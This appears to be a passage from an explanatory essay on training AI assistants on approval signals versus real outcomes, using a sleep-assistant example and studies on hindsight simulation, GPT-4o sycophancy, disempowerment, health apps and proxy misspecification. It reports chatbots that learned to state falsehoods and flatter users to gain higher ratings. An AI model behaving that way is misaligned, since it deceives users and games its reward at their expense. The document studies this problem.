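A language model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and picked the better of two conversations. In the ordinary version, it made this choice immediately after the customer's decision, which is RLHF with simulated raters. In the new version, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), it was first shown a simulated result, such as whether the purchased product met the requirement. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

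As RLHF training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the RLHF chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the RLHS chatbot correctly said that none did. With RLHS, satisfaction and utility rose together. RLHF also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

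Two hundred people recruited online then tried the chatbots, about a hundred for each version. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked about features or prices, read answers the model had written beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

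| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row contains almost no information about which chatbot is better. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so with a hundred people per chatbot, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about 0.14 between their average ratings. A developer who relied on ratings at the end of the conversation would have judged the chatbots equally good, but one of them left people with a utility of −0.16, worse than if they had all bought nothing.

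Liang and colleagues found that higher first ratings went with higher true utility among people who used the RLHS chatbot, but they found no significant relationship among those who used the RLHF chatbot. Because the relationship differed between the two chatbots, a developer can't check once that ratings track benefit and then rely on them through further training.

This is good evidence about the timing of a judgement, but the shop is an easy case for hindsight. The models were small even by 2025 standards, the researchers chose the requirements, and no one actually bought a television. More importantly, a simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but to apply the method to Maya, it would have to predict how a reminder at 10:30 affects her sleep, which is what the assistant is trying to find out.

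The assistant could instead wait until morning to ask Maya to rate the previous evening's advice. She would then know how she slept, but she still wouldn't know whether the reminder had affected her sleep.

### Assistants that agree too much

Besides making false claims about facts, as in the shop, an assistant can please people by taking their side when they ask for personal advice. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an assistant agrees with, flatters or validates the user too much.

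The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

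A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

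OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It had used user approval both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. The user trial was a poor check on the training, because a model that had learned to please people would do well in a test of whether users liked it.

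OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company that made the mistake. It does not describe any experiment that removed only the new reward, so it is hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

In it, OpenAI reports that the memory feature made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain how this happens, but one way is easy to imagine. Suppose Maya's assistant stores the accurate note "dislikes being told to put her phone away." The assistant could use the note to give the advice more tactfully, or it could stop giving the advice. If its objective is approval, it will probably stop. A more detailed user model makes it easier for an assistant both to help Maya and to tell her what she wants to hear.

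In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how sycophancy affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight turns. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved.

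People who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many participants described sycophantic models as objective or fair. The sycophantic model would have scored better on both approval and intended use, even though it made people less willing to make up.

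Cheng and colleagues also measured how common such answers were in 11 models, including GPT-4o and several Llama 3 models. On average, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. They took the writer's side 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. These models are now old and newer ones may behave differently, but the findings about how the human participants reacted should stay relevant for longer.

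The experiments give stronger evidence that people prefer the sycophantic model than that it does harm, for two reasons. First, there was no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral answers as support. The difference in willingness to apologise could therefore come from the sycophantic model making people stubborn, the disapproving model making them contrite, or both. Second, the experiments measured only what people intended to do. Nobody followed up to see whether they apologised or whether the relationship improved, and some may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, say they chose ambiguous situations for the live conversations so that people's views could change.

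### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how people rate an assistant after acting on its advice in their own lives. The researchers used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

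The classifiers looked for what Sharma and colleagues call *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or decisions that depend on personal values to the assistant. Repeatedly asking what to write to a partner and sending the answers word for word counts, but asking for help with a spreadsheet doesn't.

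In some conversations, the classifiers also found signs that the harm had occurred. The table compares each group's share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated conversations.

| What the conversation affected | Harm was possible | Signs that harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | above average | below average |
| Actions | above average | below average |

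The middle column is consistent with the experiments on sycophancy, since people tended to like conversations that put their judgement at risk. Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for the subject of the conversation but found the same pattern in every subject. Other explanations are possible, however. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who hand over their decisions may also rate more generously in general.

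In cases involving actions, ratings do fall once people have acted, but part of the drop comes from how the classifiers recognised harm. They counted regret as one sign of it, as when a user sent a message the assistant had drafted and came back to say that it didn't sound like them. People who express regret are likely to give low ratings. Somebody who sent a drafted message and was content with the result would not have shown this sign, so the drop is weak evidence of how ratings generally change after people act.

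The first row matters more for learning from outcomes. Some users in Anthropic's data had come to believe in conspiracies against them and had acted on that belief, for instance by confronting people or ending relationships. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and conversations with signs of adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These users had seen the results of their actions but interpreted them through the same false belief. In the simulated shop, by contrast, every buyer learned whether the television was 8K. A later rating is better than an earlier one only if the user has learned the relevant facts by then, which is a reason to use verified outcomes as well as hindsight ratings.

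These conversations are uncommon. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development. A personal assistant spends much of its time on the first two subjects. The study examined each conversation separately, so it missed anything a user regretted later and never mentioned.

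Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times. A preference model (another name for a reward model), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the best answer from larger and larger groups. If it rewarded disempowering answers, their share of the answers it picked should have grown with the size of the group, but the share did not change substantially.

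This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that any training on human preferences makes an assistant steadily more flattering. A preference model that also learns about honesty and harm can offset some of the flattery that raw ratings encourage. But it didn't reduce the share of disempowering answers either, and the prompts were artificial.

### When approval and return visits are good evidence

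Approval is good evidence when the user can already see the result. In the terms of the simulated shop, the foresight and hindsight values are equal if the user's beliefs after the conversation are accurate. When Maya asks for an alarm at seven and sees it set for eight, she already knows it is wrong, so a developer would gain nothing by waiting for a later outcome. Corrections worked well for the household and shopping agents described earlier because their users could also see the results.

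For some things, the user's reaction is the result. Maya doesn't want an assistant that nags her, and she can judge whether it does better than any sensor can. In the earlier calculation, a nightly reminder was worth sending only if it bothered her less than the sleep was worth to her. The watch measures her sleep, but her complaints and dismissals are the evidence of how much the reminder bothers her. An assistant that ignored her approval altogether could improve her sleep figures with reminders that made her evenings miserable.

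A bad rating may also be more informative than a good one. OpenAI still finds ChatGPT ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their actions are consistent with this. However, people also give low ratings to advice they don't want to hear, as participants did with the disapproving model in the sycophancy experiments. If Maya gives a thumbs-down to "try putting the phone away," the assistant should find out whether she thought the advice was wrong or just didn't want to hear it at a quarter past eleven.

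The case for return visits is stronger than for session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model explains why. System 1 can keep a user on the platform, but system 2 decides whether to go there at all. Coming back the next day is therefore closer to a considered judgement than reading one more item. Bing's recommendation follows the same logic. The bug raised the number of queries because people were stuck in a bad session, and Kohavi and colleagues expected such people to eventually prefer a competitor.

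Return visits are still a coarse measure. In the example with the four values of p, the user kept visiting while the benefit of a session fell from 2.5 to 0.2, and stopped only when it would have dropped below zero. A visit shows that the user expects some benefit, but not how much. The expectation can also be wrong. People said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model even after the conversation had ended, when they could have used system 2 to reconsider. People can judge fairly well whether a search engine found the page they needed, but it is harder for them to judge whether an adviser was right about their marriage.

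Maya's return visits could even fall because the assistant has helped her sleep. Satisfied users of a search engine come back because they always have something new to look for, but someone who asks for help with sleep hopes to stop needing it. If the reminders work and Maya learns to put her phone away without them, she will write fewer messages at a quarter past eleven and may turn the reminders off. An assistant that measured success by her visits would count those weeks as a failure, even though her watch recorded seven hours of sleep a night.

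## Which results should count, and how can the assistant find out what happened?

The best time for Maya's bedtime reminder depends on which result the assistant counts, and that should depend on what she wants. Suppose the assistant tries several reminder times over a few months. According to her watch, she sleeps longest, 7 hours 20 minutes, when the reminder comes at 9:30. She feels most rested when it comes at 10:30, perhaps because at 9:30 she isn't tired yet and sleeps lightly. She gets the most done at work after evenings with no reminder, because she spends the last hour of those evenings preparing for the next day.

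More sleep isn't always a good sign either. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) measured sleep in three ways: hours calculated from bedtimes and waking times, the number of awakenings, and a question about trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much. Somebody who starts sleeping ten hours a night does better on the first measure and may do worse on the third. The study combined all three into an index. That is convenient for a study, but when the measures disagree, the result depends on the weight each one gets, and somebody has to choose the weights or the rule that produces them.

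### Maya's goal now, her judgement later, and standard scales

The simplest way to choose which results should count is to ask Maya. "Sleep better" is vague, so the assistant could ask whether she would rather sleep longer or wake up fresher. She can answer before the assistant sends its first reminder, and the choice should be hers because it is her life. But she may be wrong about what will help. People who sleep badly often think about how many hours they get, and after a month she might find that the hours mattered less than she expected.

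The assistant could therefore also ask her later whether she is glad she followed the advice. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts reduced regret and sustained progress toward goals among the long-term outcomes an assistant should aim for. Maya's later judgement would be better informed than her first, as the shoppers' second ratings of the chatbots were. But by then a month of conversations with the assistant may have changed her idea of good sleep. That kind of influence could allow manipulation, which a later section discusses.

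A third option is to use psychologists' standard questionnaires, which ask everyone the same questions and so let researchers compare people and products. The WHO-5, for example, scores well-being from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 indicates poor well-being. These scores are much less useful for learning about one person. The app that Angelucci and colleagues studied improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which is comparable to some estimates for psychotherapy. A trial needs roughly 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A bedtime reminder probably does less for Maya's well-being than a mental health app would, and her assistant would have only one person's scores to detect the effect with.

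Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest two established scales, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for evaluating an assistant across a whole study, along with outcomes specific to the decision. For Maya, that outcome should probably be how rested she feels, if that is what she says she wants. The assistant should ask her again after a month whether it was the right thing to measure.

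### Inferring value from several imperfect signals

Even when the goal is clear, each signal measures it badly in its own way. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, borrow a method from the social sciences, where researchers often study things they can't observe directly, such as personality or political ideology. They treat value as a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity that affects the behaviour they can observe. They applied the method to notifications on Twitter, using data on millions of users. V is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not, and the aim is to calculate

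P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the notification)

The data never contain V, so the designer has to assume how V relates to some behaviour that can be observed. Milli and colleagues call that behaviour an *anchor*. They chose pressing the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

This invented example shows how an anchor can help estimate what other signals, such as replies, are worth without anyone deciding in advance. Suppose users receive 10,000 notifications and, as Milli and colleagues assume, value half of them. Users press "See less often" on 500, and we assume all 500 are among the 5,000 they don't value, so they press it on 10% of the notifications they don't value. If users replied to 1,000 notifications and pressed "See less often" on only 10 of those, then about 100 of the 1,000 (10/0.10) were probably ones they didn't value,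 and they valued the other 90%.

This calculation works only if replying and pressing the button are unrelated once you account for whether the user values the notification. Opening a notification doesn't meet this condition, because people often open one to find out whether they like it and then press the button. Suppose users opened 3,000 notifications and pressed the button on 360 of them. The same calculation would give 3,600 unvalued notifications out of 3,000, which makes the probability of value −20%. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when their simplest model gave negative probabilities for almost every behaviour.

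Their remedy is to let the chance of a press depend on whether the user opened the notification. This requires an estimate of how often people open notifications they don't value. The estimate came from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, on the assumption that users valued none of them. If people open 24% of random notifications, they open about 1,200 of the 5,000 unvalued ones, so the remaining 1,800 of the 3,000 opened notifications, or 60%, are valued. An opened but unvalued notification then leads to a press 30% of the time (360/1,200), which raises the estimate for replies from 90% to about 97%.

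In the real data, the correction reversed the meaning of some signals. Without it, clicking on a notification implied a 32% chance that the user valued it, lower than the 50% assumed when nothing is known about a notification. With it, a click implied 65%, following a link 84% and replying 93%. The corrected figures look sensible, but they depend on the assumption about random notifications, which Milli and colleagues describe as a rough heuristic. If Twitter had previously selected notifications to attract clicks, people might open the selected ones more often for reasons other than valuing them.

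Psychologists and educators check a measure like this by asking whether it covers everything it is meant to measure, whether people behave as they do for the reasons the designer assumes, whether the signals relate to each other as expected, whether it agrees with other measures, and whether using it has good consequences. Milli and colleagues tested only the relations between signals. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys of what users say they value, but they reported no such comparison, so it is still unclear how closely the measure matches what people care about.

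Turning the reminders off would be a poor anchor for Maya, because she might do it either when they aren't helping or when she no longer needs them. A model that treated it as proof of failure would misread every signal that tends to come before it. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "Favorite" button as an anchor for a similar reason, since people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. A better anchor would be Maya's answer when the assistant asks her, after a few weeks, whether the reminders have helped. Since she can only answer this a few times a year, developers would have to fit the model to many users and apply it to her.

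### Watches, records, questions and other people

| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Burden | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Fairly good for hours, no use for how rested she feels | Every night she wears it | Wearing and charging it | A log of her nights at home |
| Calendar and work records | Good for absences and deadlines, poor for how well she worked | Only what somebody recorded | Almost none | May include colleagues and confidential work |
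| Questions to Maya | The only direct evidence of how rested she feels, but depends on memory and mood | Mornings when she replies | Small each time, but it adds up | She decides what to reveal |
| Partner or friend | Can notice what she can't, such as snoring, but sees only part of her life | Occasional | Falls on somebody else | Another person learns about her sleep |

The accuracy of people's answers depends a lot on the question. Angelucci and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reports of their time in bed closely matched a movement sensor's readings, but they overestimated how long they slept. If Maya's watch is charging, the assistant should ask when she went to bed and when she got up, then calculate her time in bed itself.

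The question can also be very short. Angelucci and colleagues sent participants a weekly message asking them to pick a happy, neutral or sad emoji. On average 78% replied, and after 26 weeks 75% still did. The answers correlated strongly with those from much longer questionnaires. An emoji can't show why someone is unhappy, but a simple question that people keep answering may be more useful than a detailed one they soon abandon.

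Maya's assistant can combine these sources without collecting everything. The watch could send one total per night, while the minute-by-minute record stays on the watch. The assistant could ask how rested she feels on one morning in three, chosen at random. Random gaps are fairly harmless because the skipped mornings are like the ones it asks about. It is a bigger problem when Maya doesn't answer, since she may be less likely to answer after a terrible night.

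### When people with good results are more likely to reply

Suppose 100 people use an assistant to sleep better, and 40 of them improve. A month later the company asks everyone how it went. Each person who improved has a 60% chance of replying, and each of the others has a 30% chance. On average, the company hears from 24 people who improved and 18 who didn't, so 57% of replies come from people who improved, although only 40% of users did.

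If the company knew the two probabilities, it could correct the bias by dividing the number of replies from each group by that group's probability of replying. This would give 24 / 0.6 = 40 users who improved and 18 / 0.3 = 60 who didn't. But it can't calculate these probabilities from the replies, because it doesn't know how many of the 58 silent users improved. The success rate could be anywhere from 24%, if none of them did, to 82%, if all of them did.

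The company can narrow this range by modeling who replies, using something it knows about every user, such as whether they still use the app. The next table doubles the example to 200 users so that the numbers stay whole.

| | Users | Replies | Replies reporting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still use the app | 68 | 51 | 42 |
| Stopped using it | 132 | 33 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 48 |

The raw success rate is again 48/84, or 57%. But three-quarters of the people who still use the app replied, compared with a quarter of those who stopped. Dividing each group's reported successes by its reply rate gives 42/0.75 + 6/0.25 = 56 + 24 = 80 successes among 200 users, which is the correct 40%.

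The correction assumes that, among people who still use the app, those who improved are as likely to reply as those who didn't, and that the same is true among people who stopped. The table was built to make this true, but in practice it may be false, and the replies can't show whether it is. If people who stopped using the app are more likely to reply when they've improved, the corrected figure will be too high. Every group also needs some people who reply, since the model can't learn anything about a group in which no one does.

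The company can test the assumption by picking some of the silent users at random and trying hard to reach them. In the original example, 16 of the 58 silent users had improved. If the company reaches a random 29 of them, it will find about 8 who improved, which implies 16 among the 58 and 40 in total. Repeated attempts to reach people cost money and use up some of their goodwill.

Biased replies sometimes distort a comparison between groups less than they distort a single success rate. Suppose 60% of users improve with a new version of the assistant and 40% with the old one, and both groups have the reply habits above. Among those who reply, 75% and 57% will have improved. The gap is 18 points instead of 20, and the better version still looks better. But this holds only if the new version doesn't change who replies. Angelucci and colleagues found that people with access to the app were 9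 percentage points more likely than the others to miss the weekly emoji question, so they also calculated bounds by discarding the highest or lowest answers in the group that replied more until the response rates matched.

### Six months with a mental health app

The trial by Angelucci and colleagues is one of the few large studies that followed people for months after they started using an AI product for personal problems. The researchers recruited 1,964 women in Mexico with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half of them free access to Mindsurf, an app with a mood diary, guided exercises, self-assessments and an AI chatbot trained on cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. Participants answered surveys after one, two and six months.

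The women with access did better on depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Across the surveys, 50% of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the women without access. Severe depression also fell by 2.7 percentage points. The women with access slept about 10 minutes longer a night and missed 16% fewer days of work, or 0.08 fewer days a week. The trial found no significant overall effect on two cognitive tasks.

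Most of the women had stopped using the app long before the final survey. The share of those with access who used it fell from 82% in the first week to 10% by the 26th, yet the index of mental health was still 0.25 standard deviations higher after six months. Extending access from three months to six for a random half of the treated women raised use by 39% but produced no further improvement. A company that judged the app by continued use would have concluded that it was failing.

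The surveys reached 95%, 94% and 82% of participants, with no sign that the two groups dropped out at different rates. However, the main outcomes are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had the app. As one of several checks for exaggeration, the researchers told some randomly chosen participants what they expected to find, and this didn't increase the reported benefits. That makes it less likely that the women were giving the answers the researchers wanted, but disappointment may still have affected the answers of women without the app.

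To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations, so they could establish that access to the whole app helped, but not whether the AI's advice was good or whether the exercises alone would have helped as much. An assistant trying to learn which evening suggestion helps Maya would need the kind of detail this trial left out.

### Better decisions and the same recovery

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, show how much the conclusion can depend on which outcome is measured. The clinics use a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Red warnings interrupt the clinician, and yellow ones are optional.

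Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

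The physicians were judging written records, though, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement could be better documentation. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether there had been an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and asked if they felt better. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the study would have needed about 24,000 answers in each group, and it had fewer than 8,000. Only about 38.5% of patients answered, so Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

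An outcome can look objective and still behave like an approval signal, even when it is observed in the patient's life days later. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones). The researchers suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If Penda had counted staying away from other clinics as a success, it would have rewarded bad prescriptions.

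Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues made patients' health the main outcome of a later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They followed patients for 14 days and had experts judge whose treatment had failed. They lost fewer than 1% of patients to follow-up, partly because they enrolled only people willing to be contacted.

| Measure in the later trial | With AI Consult | Without |
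|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Typical patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Quality of recorded treatment plans | Better | Worse |

The two groups had different mixes of clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit remains possible. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

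So an assistant can improve decisions without producing a detectable improvement in people's lives. One reason is that advice has to be followed. In a review of 1,000 red warnings, experts considered more than 90% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only about a fifth of them completely. The clinicians were professionals at work, and Maya will be alone with her phone at half past ten. Another reason is that recovery depends on much more than the visit, as Maya's sleep depends on much more than a reminder. Rare and serious outcomes also need enormous amounts of data, so an assistant will be tempted to learn from frequent outcomes that matter less. (Whether an early result can predict a later one is a separate question with its own section.)

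### A mode that aims at long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and they could choose whether the assistant simply does what they ask, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them as a coach would. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why and let the user overrule it.

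Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but repeated for weeks it can keep the user from facing the situation. Ratings of single replies would never penalise this pattern. They propose three kinds of training signal that might penalise it, in order of cost.

- **Features of each reply.** Developers score whether a reply does things that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or offering support without endorsing everything the user thinks. This is cheap, but somebody still has to show that these features lead to better lives.
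- **Predicted outcomes.** A second model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and its predictions serve as rewards along the way. Developers still have to decide which outcome it should predict.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations.** Developers favour the conversations that end in less regret or more clarity. This avoids having to judge each reply separately, but it requires people to report back over time.

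The easiest signal to collect is the least connected to users' actual lives. Anderson and colleagues argue for trying to train a system on such signals but did not do so with any of the three, so the objections to their argument matter.

Critics might say that follow-ups are too sparse, biased and specific to one area of life to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody checks against long-term results. This is a good answer to anyone who defends the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that reported outcomes are good enough to train on. The Mexican trial kept 82% of its participants for six months, but they had signed a pledge to take part and received US$15. Penda's routine phone calls reached fewer than 40% of patients, and a commercial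 assistant would probably do no better. That response rate may be enough to compare two versions of an assistant, with the corrections described above. Training on such replies would be riskier, because it could favour whatever makes satisfied people answer. Anderson and colleagues seem to agree, since they propose using follow-ups for evaluation first and for training only where researchers have validated them.

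Anderson and colleagues call for signals that are opt-in, minimal and privacy-preserving. This is easy enough for Maya's sleep, which takes one number from her watch and one question in the morning. It is much harder for relationships, which are among the subjects the mode is meant for. Maya can agree to share how an argument with her partner turned out, but her partner hasn't agreed to that. If the assistant asks only about Maya's regret, it can't learn whether its advice hurt her partner, and Anderson and colleagues want the mode to account for harm to others. They also want it to watch for growing distress, disrupted sleep and dependence on the assistant, which means keeping sensitive information across many conversations. They don't explain in their reply how to do all this with minimal data.

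The last objection is paternalism, meaning that the company would impose its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should have choice, transparency and the right to overrule the assistant. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults and labels still steer people, and say that companies should have both audited. Still, consent makes the proposal much easier to defend, particularly because the ordinary assistant would remain available.

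But Maya should be able to change the assistant's goal as well as overrule its advice. If developers train the mode on a fixed measure of well-being, she can ignore its suggestions or switch it off, but it will still pursue the same goal the next time she uses it. If she decides that Thursday evenings with friends are worth a short night, the assistant should stop counting Friday's tiredness as a failure. If it still brings up the tiredness every Friday, it hasn't learned what she wants, even if it always lets her overrule it.

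## Why does more data not correct a badly chosen measure?

One week of watch data raised the assistant's confidence only from 50% to 64%, mostly because Maya's sleep varies so much from night to night. More nights would solve that problem, because long and short nights cancel out in the average. Over 28 nights, the average would typically be off by about 11 minutes, half as much as over seven.

*Proxy misspecification* is a wrong assumption about how a proxy relates to the user's benefit, and more data doesn't correct it. If the assistant misreads one tap on a reminder, it will misread the next hundred in the same way and become more confident each time.

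### Thirty reminders and a false belief

Suppose Maya has stopped wearing her watch, and the assistant judges the reminders by whether she taps "OK". It assumes that she taps "OK" on 70% of reminders if they help her sleep and on 30% if they don't. The reminders don't help, but she taps "OK" on 60% of them because that is the quickest way to clear the screen.

Over 30 evenings she taps 18 times. Each tap multiplies the odds that the reminders help by 0.7/0.3, and each reminder she ignores divides the odds by the same amount:

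odds = (0.7/0.3)¹⁸ × (0.3/0.7)¹² = (7/3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1

The assistant started from even odds and is now 99.4% sure of something false. Another month like this one would take the odds to about 26,000 to 1. The arithmetic is correct and would have given the right answer if the assumption had been true. The assistant expects nine taps in 30 from useless reminders, and that count would have produced odds of 26,000 to 1 against the reminders being useful.

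Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to beliefs after many observations when none of the available hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, what the prior allowed and what produced the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that, under certain conditions, beliefs gather around the allowed hypotheses closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is how much better the true probabilities predict the data than the hypothesis does, on average and on a logarithmic scale.

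For Maya's taps, the two divergences are

from 60% to 70%: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

from 60% to 30%: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

Both hypotheses are wrong about how often she taps, but the first is much closer. The difference, 0.169, is the average amount that the logarithm of the odds grows with each reminder. Over 30 reminders this adds up to 5.08, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 161.

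"Closest" here means closest at predicting taps. The assistant's first hypothesis combines a claim about tapping (70%) with a claim about sleep (the reminders help). It fits the data best because of the first claim, but the assistant ends up believing the second as well.

Beliefs based on a wrong model may also never settle, as Berk showed with an example. If Maya tapped on exactly half of her reminders in the long run, the two hypotheses would be equally close to the truth. After 100 reminders, 55 taps would give odds of about 4,800 to 1 that the reminders help, and 45 taps would give the same odds that they don't. Both counts are quite likely, so the assistant could be almost certain of one answer in spring and of the opposite in autumn.

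### Inferring what people want from what they do

An assistant faces the same problem when it tries to work out what Maya wants from what she does. The standard method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes a model of how people choose, then looks for the reward function (a score for each situation and action) that would make the observed behaviour likely under that model.

Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. One model assumes that Alice chooses well apart from some random noise. A person like that would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after she has put it off for six days, the model gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about it. A second model allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never gives a high probability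 that she doesn't care. When she finally finishes the task, the first model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started.

Maya scrolls most nights although she would rather sleep. An assistant using the first model would conclude that she prefers scrolling, and each further night would strengthen that conclusion.

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the reward function inferred from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give one pessimistic answer and one optimistic one. The pessimistic answer is a theorem that applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose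 real reward function is very far from the inferred one. The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

The optimistic theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity, and then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person and the model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a number in the reward function has started to make a person less likely to choose an option, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose that option again. Hong and colleagues admit that even a simple navigation problem can violate it. In their experiments, though, better models did lead to better inferences. They collected attempts by ten people to land a simulated spacecraft, trained a program to imitate them, and then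 moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank along the way. This is encouraging, but each step moved the model straight towards the right answer, and a researcher trying to improve a model of Maya doesn't know which direction that is.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what a method would infer from unlimited data, so none of the errors they find come from noise. A method that assumes people always choose the best action can infer the wrong thing if that assumption is even slightly off. A method that assumes people choose better actions more often is more robust. It correctly identifies the best behaviour for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, even if it is wrong about how random their choices are. Maya's scrolling doesn't meet this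 condition, because what she does most often isn't what is best for her.

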